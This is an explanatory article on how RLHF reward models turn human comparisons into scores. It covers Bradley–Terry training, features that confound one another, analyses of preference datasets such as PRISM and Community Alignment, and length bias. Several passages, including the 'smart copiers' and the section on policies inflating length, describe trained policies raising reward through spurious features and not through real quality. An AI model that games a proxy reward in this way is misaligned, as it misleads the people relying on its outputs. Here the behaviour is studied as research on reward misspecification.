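# What Reward Models Learn from Human Comparisons: Length, Hedging, Condescension and Topicality

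## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how well people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants need such estimates because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built one of the early systems of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They collected 60,000 human choices for a summarisation task, and the reward model then scored the two million responses generated during training.

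The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its weakness is that the reward model learns whatever predicts the choices people made. Those predictors can include a response's correctness, but also its length, its use of words like "perhaps", a lecturing tone, or how closely it keeps to the question. A feature is any such property that can differ between two responses. Fairly simple arithmetic explains how a feature comes to affect the score and what happens when two features occur together.

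### From a choice to a number

Each training comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and an annotator's choice between them. The annotator may be a paid worker or a user who clicks on the better answer. Annotators choose between responses instead of scoring them because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. Those experiments showed four responses at a time, but comparisons now usually use two. Choices are also noisy. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summarisation datasets, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

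The network starts life as a language model. A language model ends in an output layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To make a reward model, the developer takes that layer off and puts a single column of weights in its place. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the result as

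r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the list of numbers in the network's final layer at the last token, and w the new column of weights. The last token is the natural place to read the score, because each position in such a network can draw only on the text before it, and only the last has the whole response behind it. Training adjusts w and usually the layers beneath it too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a single pass through the comparisons as the most common practice, since further passes invite the network to memorise them.

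Developers then use the reward model to score responses from a second language model, the policy. They can sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection), or train the policy with reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses more often.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, the rule becomes

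P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and the description is exact. Each comparison produces a gradient that pushes the two scores apart, with a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. That magnitude is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen response already leads by 3.

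Suppose one kind of response wins 75 of 100 comparisons with another. In training, each win raises the difference between their scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the reward model's predicted probability of a win, and each loss lowers it in proportion to P. The effects of the 75 wins and 25 losses balance when P is 0.75, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A 60% win rate would give a difference of 0.41, and a 90% win rate would give 2.20.

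If one kind of response wins every comparison, no opposing results limit the difference in scores, so it keeps growing until training stops and can become very large. Puri and Prakash measured one widely used reward model on pairs of sound and harmful advice and found a mean margin of 37 in favour of the sound advice. Taken literally, that margin implies odds of about 10 to the power of 16 to one, which no set of human choices could support. The ordering is surely right, but the size of the margin reflects how training went rather than the level of agreement among people.

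The rule uses only the difference between the two scores. Suppose a reward model adds 50 points to every response to a question about tax law. Both responses in any comparison on tax law gain 50 points, so the difference and the loss stay the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the general result that adding any function of the prompt to the score leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. Likewise, the annotator's choice carries no information about a trait that both responses share, such as politeness.

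A raw score means little by itself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran ten leading open reward models on the same prompt and the same set of one-token responses, and the average score ranged from about −30 for one model to about 17 for another. Comparing scores across prompts is nearly as risky. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, points out that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data doesn't show how scores for poems relate to scores for code. A developer who discards every response below a fixed score may then be discarding responses because of the type of prompt they answer.

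The prompt still matters when it changes the value of a feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level differs between summaries and creative writing. This effect does not cancel, because it changes the difference in score between the two responses. A reward model can therefore learn from comparisons that brevity suits summaries, though not that summaries are better than stories.

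### Scores for responses that nobody compared

In its original setting, the Bradley–Terry model rates a fixed set of items, such as the players in a league. Each player's rating comes from that player's own games, so a new player has none. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses that a reward model has a different job, because one function has to score every possible prompt and response. The paper traces a way to rate new items to 1973, when Springall treated a player's ability as a weighted sum of the player's features. Once the weights are known, the model can use those features to rate someone who hasn't played any games.

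A reward model works this way, using features that the network computes. The score is w · h, where h is the network's internal representation of a response and w is the set of weights. The difference between two responses' scores is therefore a weighted sum of the differences in their representations. When a new response shares features with earlier ones, the model applies the same weights to them. Shared features also explain how a win rate like 75% can arise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often at most one person has judged a given pair, so the rate describes the many pairs that share a difference.

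Some of the internal features have recognisable content. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) split a reward model's internal state into many separate features and sorted them by whether their activity correlated positively or negatively with human choices. One feature responded to calculation and programming, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respectful communication. GPT-4o named the features based on the passages that activated them, so the names are best treated as rough labels.

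Christian and colleagues asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, roughly 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Annotators could have seen hardly any of these as responses, yet the scores were orderly. Words with positive associations scored higher than words with negative ones, and one model put variants of "love" at the top. The two models that the researchers examined most closely also placed words for minority groups near the bottom, among terms for crimes or scraps of computer code. The researchers attribute this to such words appearing disproportionately often in the unsafe examples that annotators rejected. This explanation is a plausible conjecture about the training data, and it doesn't require any annotator to have been biased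 against the groups.

### Hedging and deflection: a worked example

A small invented dataset shows the general pattern behind that last case most clearly. Hedging is wording that marks an answer as uncertain while still giving it, such as "It was probably 1847." Deflection is wording that avoids giving an answer, such as "I'm not certain; what makes you ask?" Suppose that every response in the training comparisons that hedges also deflects. Each comparison pairs one such response with a plain answer that is otherwise the same, and the hedged response wins 25% of the time.

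Write the score as a weight for hedging plus a weight for deflection. The training data then require

hedging weight + deflection weight = ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10

and they require nothing else. Every pair of weights with this sum predicts every training comparison equally well and has exactly the same loss. The pairs part ways only when a new kind of response turns up, one that hedges and does answer the question. Its score relative to a plain answer is the hedging weight alone.

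| Hedging weight | Deflection weight | Predicted win rate, hedges and deflects | Predicted win rate, hedges but answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 25% | 50% |
| −0.22 | −0.88 | 25% | 45% |
| −0.55 | −0.55 | 25% | 37% |
| −0.88 | −0.22 | 25% | 29% |
| −1.10 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

The reward model might give an honest "probably 1847" no penalty, or it might apply the whole penalty that annotators meant for evasion. This range assumes that neither the hedging weight nor the deflection weight is positive, but a hedging weight of +0.5 with a deflection weight of −1.6 would fit the comparisons just as well.

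The split depends on the network and on how the developer trains it. If the two weights start at zero and the network represents both features equally strongly, every training step moves both weights by the same amount and the penalty divides evenly, which gives −0.55 and the 37% win rate. If the internal signal for hedging is twice as strong as the signal for deflection, the hedging weight grows twice as fast and is multiplied by a signal twice as large, so hedging receives four fifths of the penalty, as in the −0.88 row. This holds for a linear score on fixed features; a real network also changes its features during training. Hedging could well be the stronger signal, because a few stock phrases are enough to identify it, while recognising deflection requires checking the response against the question.

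Pretraining, the phase in which the original language model learned from large amounts of text, sets the strength of these signals before training on comparisons begins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that pretraining matters. It compares pairs of reward models trained on identical comparisons with identical settings, one starting from a Llama model and the other from a Gemma model. On the "greatest thing ever" question, the Llama version ranked words of achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma version ranked words of love and friendship higher. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even with that many, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.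 These results show that the starting network determines part of what the comparisons leave undetermined, but the tests used one-word answers about values, so they do not measure how any network would divide a penalty between hedging and deflection.

In the invented example, a million more comparisons of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the hedging and deflection weights. To separate the two weights, annotators would also need to judge a different kind of pair, such as a plain answer against a response that hedges but still answers. If they chose the hedged answers 45% of the time, the hedging weight would be −0.20 and the deflection weight would be −0.90.

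Real features seldom coincide perfectly, so how badly a reward model confuses two of them depends on how strongly they are correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They replaced the annotator with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then built training sets in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was reversed, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, with 50% being chance. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so damaging levels of correlation occur in ordinary data. The paper acknowledges that the model could still have separated the two ratings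 with unlimited data. With finite data it separated them poorly, and a conventional test on held-out comparisons would have missed the problem.

Researchers call a feature spurious when it predicts choices in the training data but does not itself make a response good. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires that the score stay the same when only spurious features, such as length or style, change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also separates causal from spurious attributes, and fits weights to the differences between two answers in both. A reward model's reliance on spurious features is called causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attributes it to how little information a bare choice contains, and proposes collecting the annotator's reasons as well. All of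 these methods need some source of knowledge beyond the choices. In the example above, the comparisons cannot show whether hedging is spurious, so a developer who declares it spurious is making a judgment about what a good answer is.

Annotators can also be confounders in the strict sense, because the same person can influence both which question is asked and which answer is preferred. Medical experts, for example, ask more technical questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on everyone's choices then gets examples of jargon being preferred on technical questions, but not of how a layman would have judged the same answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Their reward models received the judging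 standard as an input. When each set of prompts appeared with only its own standard in training, all three model designs scored just below 55% accuracy on prompts paired with the other standard. The labels for these new pairings were synthetic, so the exact figure is less certain than the direction of the effect.

### Annotators, reward model, policy

A sentence such as "human feedback discourages hedging" can mean that annotators choose hedged answers less often, that the reward model gives them lower scores, or that the policy writes fewer of them. Each is a separate claim about a separate thing, and each needs its own evidence. (Whether annotators' choices match what they would value on reflection is a different matter again.)

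A reward model can favour features that people, on average, slightly disfavour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data for several leading open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a list would therefore be worth 0.64 points if the responses differed in nothing else, but a response with a list may also be more thorough. To isolate the reward model's own behaviour, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them back, so that both versions had been through rewriting. They scored each pair with reward models and asked three people to judge 100 pairs per feature. Across length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the presence of the feature correlated on average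 at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

The people who judged the rewrites were not the annotators who produced the training data, so part of the gap between reward models and people may be a difference in taste between the two groups. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list structure. Still, a reward model's score is poor evidence of what people like about any one feature.

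Getting from the score to the policy takes another step. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, and Christian and colleagues, in the paper on pretraining, give the ideal result that such training approximates:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

where β sets how hard the training pushes. (A bonus that depends on the prompt alone drops out here too, since it multiplies every response to that prompt equally.) Suppose that hedged answers score 0.55 below plain ones and β is 1. The odds of hedging shrink by a factor of about 0.58. A policy that used to hedge 40% of the time now does so 28% of the time, while one that hedged 2% of the time drops to 1.2%, a change that few users would notice. With β at 4, the first policy would fall to 7%. The reward model is identical in all three cases.

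Reasoning backwards from the policy is harder still, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they trained models to summarise text. The trained policies became what they called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source text and skipping irrelevant openings. Annotators preferred the results to summaries written by people, but not to a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers saw two possible reasons. One was that they had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The other was that some annotators were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Copying and accuracy went together, much as hedging and deflection do in the invented dataset, and separating them would have taken comparisons in which a copied summary was misleading or a newly worded one was accurate.

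## What human comparisons contain

A reward model can learn a feature from human comparisons only if the compared responses differ in that feature and annotators' choices vary with that difference. Researchers can check both conditions in the data before training a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built an automatic method for doing this and applied it to seven public datasets. In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked more closely at one of the seven and compared what people rewarded with what they had said they wanted.

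The seven datasets record the choices of quite different people. In HH-RLHF, paid annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users vote between two answers to their own prompt. PRISM and Community Alignment recruited people from several countries to capture differences in values. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post and treats upvotes as choices. PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety, and the seventh dataset is the mixture of comparisons used to train the open model Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations. They also removed questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, because correctness may dominate the choices there, so their findings are about advice, opinion and conversation.

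### Finding features without naming them in advance

Researchers usually study such data by picking a feature, such as politeness, and measuring whether annotators favour it. This can only test features somebody has already thought of. Movva and colleagues instead start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compute an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each of the two responses and subtract one from the other. This largely cancels whatever the responses share, much as the Bradley–Terry rule does.

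Nobody can read 1,536 differences directly, so the first step passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress its input into a few active numbers and rebuild the input from them. The encoder produces 32 numbers, keeps only the strongest (about four per pair on average) and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then reconstructs all 1,536 differences from those few, which works well only if the 32 numbers stand for differences that recur across many pairs, such as one response using lists while the other doesn't. Each number measures one feature, and its sign shows which response has more of it. The autoencoder is trained without the annotators' choices.

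The second step gives each feature a name. GPT-5 receives five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what separates the responses. It does this five times with different examples. For each description, a smaller model then marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if that correlation could still be due to chance. Fidelity averaged only 0.33, so the descriptions capture the gist of a feature but miss a good deal. The researchers treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading examples.

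The third step brings in the choices, with a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · length difference)

where σ is the logistic function, z the feature's value for the pair, and the length difference the gap in word count. Including length keeps a feature from getting credit merely because longer responses tend to have more of it. The researchers then convert β into a win-rate change, the difference in predicted probability between pairs where A shows the feature more and pairs where B does. They shuffled the order of the responses, so a change of +19 points means roughly that the response with more of the feature wins 59.5% of the time and the other 40.5%.

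Each regression controls only for length, so when two features tend to occur together, each is credited with their joint effect. Hedging and deflection posed this problem in the invented dataset, and the description of one HH-RLHF feature covers both expressing uncertainty and deflecting. The regressions also show association, not cause. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. That point matters more for predicting a reward model's behaviour. But a win-rate change of −10 is weak evidence that people would mind the feature if nothing else about the response changed.

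### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues describe a dataset of comparisons as the product of three distributions:

P(prompt) · P(response A, response B | prompt) · P(choice | prompt, response A, response B)

The second factor determines the measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between paired responses. The third determines the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which response people choose. People can express a preference about a feature only if it is measurable. If a feature never varies within a pair, its effect on the score can come only from pretraining or from a correlated feature.

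Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate this with a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the language model that supplies the candidates almost always writes secular replies, the comparisons can't reveal this difference, however many annotators take part. The paper shows that this happens in practice. The researchers gave 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts and had them choose between answers that expressed different values. They also collected answers from 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people's scores. When a model produced four candidates by ordinary random sampling, at least one expressed traditional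 values in only 15% of cases.

To address this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons.

PRISM, by contrast, takes the older approach of drawing on many models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a survey followed by live conversations, held in November and December 2023, with responses from 21 models that were then at the frontier. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the model rated highest in the opening turn supplied all later responses in that conversation. In both datasets, some participants received the same instruction to start a conversation about values.

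Movva and colleagues found very different features in PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, they mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages at all. About 23% of pairs differ in whether the response gives an informative answer or a refusal or brief acknowledgement, and 20% differ in whether it declines to offer an opinion on a controversial topic. In Community Alignment, the responses differ in substance, such as whether they offer practical detail or spiritual reflection (27% of pairs), technological or other kinds of solutions (11%), and luxury or economy (10%). None of the 31 features described for Community Alignment is about refusing, so a reward model trained only on that dataset would have little basis for learning when people want a refusal. Training only on PRISM would teach it little about whether people prefer luxury or economy.

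The most likely reason is that the projects generated their responses differently, though their prompts and participants also differed. Smitha Milli worked on both papers, so the analysis by Movva and colleagues isn't a fully independent check on the new sampling method. Another drawback of the method is that a model told to vary its values will sometimes express them where they aren't relevant, such as by giving environmental advice in an answer about formal wear.

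The list of features leaves out some of the ways responses differ, so a feature missing from it may still vary between responses. With 128 slots instead of 32, the autoencoder found 72 distinct features in Community Alignment, up from 24. The extra features were generally more repetitive and, averaged over the seven datasets, did not improve predictions of people's choices.

### How much of the choices the features explain

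If the features capture what matters to annotators, they should predict which response an annotator picks. Movva and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair in which response A won above a random pair in which response B won. Guessing gives 0.5. As a benchmark, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Across five datasets, the features reached a mean AUC of 0.672 and the reward model reached 0.766.

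| Dataset | 32 features | Full response embeddings | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |

On Chatbot Arena, a handful of nameable features predicts votes nearly as well as the reward model does, which suggests that much of what a reward model can learn from these votes is fairly simple. On HH-RLHF, the features achieve only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they give a quite incomplete account of what that dataset teaches. Most of the shortfall is already present in the full embeddings, before the autoencoder compresses them. The embeddings cover only the response, while the reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it may be detecting whether an answer is right for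 its question. Adding terms for the interaction between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes a small part of the gap.

A second check used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which were not given to the autoencoder. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The gap is large enough to show that the features often concern what annotators had in mind. However, the standard for a match was loose, since a third of explanations matched inactive features. The judge's instructions were also to ignore direction, so an annotator's praise for a response that discussed AI would count as a match for a feature described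 as avoiding the subject.

Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that significantly predicted choices. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) approaches the same task by prompting. A language model reads comparisons and proposes principles that might explain them. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each reproduces the original choices. The principles that do best form a short "constitution", which is judged by how often a language model following it makes the same choices as the annotators. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from this method and their own on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. On Chatbot Arena,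 *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed the preference for Markdown formatting and produced broader principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, its principles contributed more than their features in a regression that included both. Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, and they concede that the two may complement each other. The prompting method uses only expressed preferences, so a developer cannot use it to discover that the responses never varied on something important.

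### Opposite choices in different datasets

Because the autoencoder learns a separate set of features for each dataset, its results cannot be compared directly across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore wrote twelve broader descriptions and had a language model mark which response fitted each one better, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. They again held length constant.

Several features made a response more likely to win in some datasets and less likely in others. A flippant joke helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on Chatbot Arena, while in PRISM it carried the largest penalty of any feature tested. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stressed harms, and Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it. The datasets also conflicted on safety, with Arena users voting against refusals and HH-RLHF's annotators tending to prefer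 them.

Direct, on-topic answers did well across datasets. So did structured formatting, though the size of its effect varied widely. Headings, lists and bold text scored +19 points on Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, narrative prose in place of a list scored −48 points, which means the prose answer won only about 26% of such pairs. An apparent exception is a PRISM feature described as a single high-level response without lists or step-by-step instructions, which scored +5. That description combines the lack of a list with the level of detail, so the advantage may have nothing to do with formatting.

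Averages also hide disagreement among the annotators of a single dataset. In Community Alignment, the strongest preference was for lists, but individuals also differed most on this preference. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, and the preference varied with age, education and gender.

The signs of the effects in this comparison are more trustworthy than their sizes. For PRISM, the researchers compared only the best-rated response with the worst-rated one, and for Reddit, they kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Such clear-cut pairs tend to make effects look larger than they would across all pairs.

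Any of the three distributions could produce a reversal, so it would also be hasty to conclude that Reddit users and paid annotators have opposite tastes. For example, a forum member's joke under a light-hearted post has little in common with a chatbot's joke in reply to a medical worry, even though both get the same label. Separating taste from setting would require the same people to judge the same pairs in both contexts, and neither study did that.

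Developers often pool several datasets to train one reward model, which can cancel out opposite preferences. Suppose that jokes win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of equal size. The pooled win rate is 50%, which gives jokes a weight of zero, although neither group of annotators was indifferent. If the first dataset is twice as large, the pooled rate is 53% and the weight is 0.13, so the weight takes the sign of the larger dataset's preference. A network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt could learn a separate weight for each, just as it can learn that brevity suits summaries. How well it does this depends on how different the prompts look.

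### What people rewarded in PRISM

Chen and colleagues chose twelve features in advance, measured each with a simple program, and estimated how much each contributed to people's ratings. PRISM suits this analysis because participants rated every response from 1 to 100, and up to four models answered the same opening prompt. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

Their regression predicts a response's rating from all twelve features together, so each feature's weight is estimated with the other eleven held fixed. It also includes a separate term for each conversation, which removes the effect of anything the competing responses share, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. Other terms account for which model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen. Without the term for the model, length might seem to raise ratings only because the better models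 wrote more. The weights below are in rating points per standard deviation of the feature among responses to the same prompt.

| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Similarity between the embeddings of response and prompt | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 | 0.20 |
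| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 | 0.19 |
| Coherence | Freedom from cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | +1.58 | 0.22 |
| Caution phrases | Phrases such as "consult a" or "please note" | +0.05 | 0.16 |

The other six weights were all smaller than one point. Phrases of praise or validation, such as "great question", were worth 0.09.

Length has the largest weight, but it doesn't dominate the ratings. The best and worst responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, roughly nine times the length weight. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. These measures therefore don't account for most of what made people rate one answer above another. The median response was only 57 words, so the length result doesn't show that people would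 rate a 900-word answer above a 600-word one.

In later turns, participants compared two responses from the same model. Length, relevance, coherence and refusal language kept the same signs, with smaller weights (1.84 for length). This makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects which models people liked, but it doesn't establish cause. A longer response may contain more facts or answer more parts of the question, and we can't distinguish that from padding by counting words.

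The result for caution phrases needs the most careful interpretation. A weight near zero might mean that people didn't care about caution. Because the phrase count treats all warnings alike, it might equally mean that people welcomed a warning about mixing medicines and resented one about baking bread, and that the two reactions cancelled out.

### What people said they wanted

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them. Chen and colleagues used seven of these qualities, including factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness. Most people rated nearly everything as important (helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100), so the researchers mainly used each person's relative priorities. They designed a text measure for each quality, such as the number of caution phrases for safety and the density of numbers and names for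 factuality. If people know what they want and the measures are sound, someone who puts safety first should give more weight to caution phrases than other people do.

On average they didn't. The increase in weight that went with a higher priority averaged 0.09 rating points over the seven qualities, with a standard error of 0.08. An obvious explanation is that people lack insight into their own judgments, which decades of psychological research would support. Chen and colleagues found grounds for another one. After each conversation, participants had also rated how well their chosen response did on the same seven qualities. Most of the text measures barely tracked these perceptions. The correlation-like coefficient between caution phrases and perceived safety was −0.01, and the one between density of names and numbers and perceived factuality was 0.01. Length did better than the purpose-built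 measure, at 0.09 for perceived factuality. (These associations may be understated, because people rated only the response they had chosen and mostly gave it high marks.)

The researchers then replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. They randomly split the participants in half, averaged how creative, factual or safe the first half had found each of the 21 models' responses, and tested the second half's priorities against these averages. This time the priorities did predict ratings, with a mean coefficient of 0.93 and a standard error of 0.23. People who ranked creativity relatively high gave relatively higher ratings to models that the first half had found creative. When the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities, for example by pairing creativity with perceived safety, the mean coefficient fell to −0.06.

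This is good evidence that the stated priorities are informative and that the first test failed at least partly because its measures were crude, but it does not rule out poor self-insight. An average over many raters is much steadier than a phrase count in a single response, and that alone can strengthen an association. The averages also describe whole models, and they are very highly correlated with one another because people usually find the same models both helpful and factual.

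A reward model can learn spurious features when annotators' perceptions of a text differ from what it contains. The model receives only the text and the choice. If annotators pick the answer that seems more factual, and longer answers tend to seem more factual, length will help to predict the choice whether or not the extra words contain any facts. Asking annotators for their reasons would not reveal this. Participants' stated reasons for a choice were closely related to their perceptions of the same quality (a coefficient of 0.55) and hardly related to the measured features (0.05 or less). Someone who chose a response partly for its length would typically report that it was informative.

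Concrete requests were more revealing than abstract priorities. Some participants wrote in their feedback that answers should be shorter or longer, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. The program that detected these requests missed roughly four out of five, so the evidence comes from the most explicit ones. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested how well an AI agent could predict people's choices. The agent generally predicted choices better from past choices than from people's own descriptions of their preferences, and as few as two well-chosen examples matched the descriptions. The experiment's questions concerned attitudes to risk, which vary in far fewer ways than written answers do.

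In PRISM, past choices were much less useful. Participants differed consistently in how much they valued length, but six conversations per person were too few to estimate any one person's weight accurately. A model using the same weights for everybody ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly, and the best source of personal information added only 0.13 percentage points. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings will learn something close to the average. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If individual weights follow a bell curve, as the estimate assumes, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal, so the average weight is wrong for them because it favors longer ones.

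## Length: rewarding long answers and penalising them

Of the twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM, length had the largest effect on ratings, though a modest one. Reward models have often given length far more weight than those raters did. The first sign was that policies wrote longer responses after reinforcement learning. Researchers reported this from 2020 onwards and mostly attributed it to the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the growth to the reward model instead. Developers have since worked to remove the preference for long answers, and several of the best reward models now err by penalising them.

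### Reward gains that came from extra words

For each of three settings, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and used its scores to train a policy. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open questions. Stack takes technical questions from the StackExchange forums and treats the answer with more upvotes as the chosen one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each conversation, and no human judged them. The rejected response came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

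The policies' scores and the length of their responses both rose during training. The researchers sorted responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training had improved responses of every length, scores within the bands would have risen about as much as the overall average. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, but scores within bands rose by only 0.02, or 2% of the total.

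This method is unreliable when few responses from before and after training fall in the same length band, as happened with WebGPT and Stack. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with a stronger penalty, which kept them closer to the original model. Gains within bands then made up 15% of the total gain on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's original policy already wrote close to the maximum length, so it had less to gain from writing more.

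Next, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded a policy only for coming close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets ranged from 120 to 250 tokens. A panel of language models, used in place of human judges, then compared each trained policy's responses with those of the original policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, original policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
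| Average tokens after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight original responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training for length alone did about as well as training with the reward model. The panel may favour long answers, as the researchers acknowledge, but training for length must also have changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight original responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model kept the policy from repeating itself, so it had to add description to reach its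 target length. Without that penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

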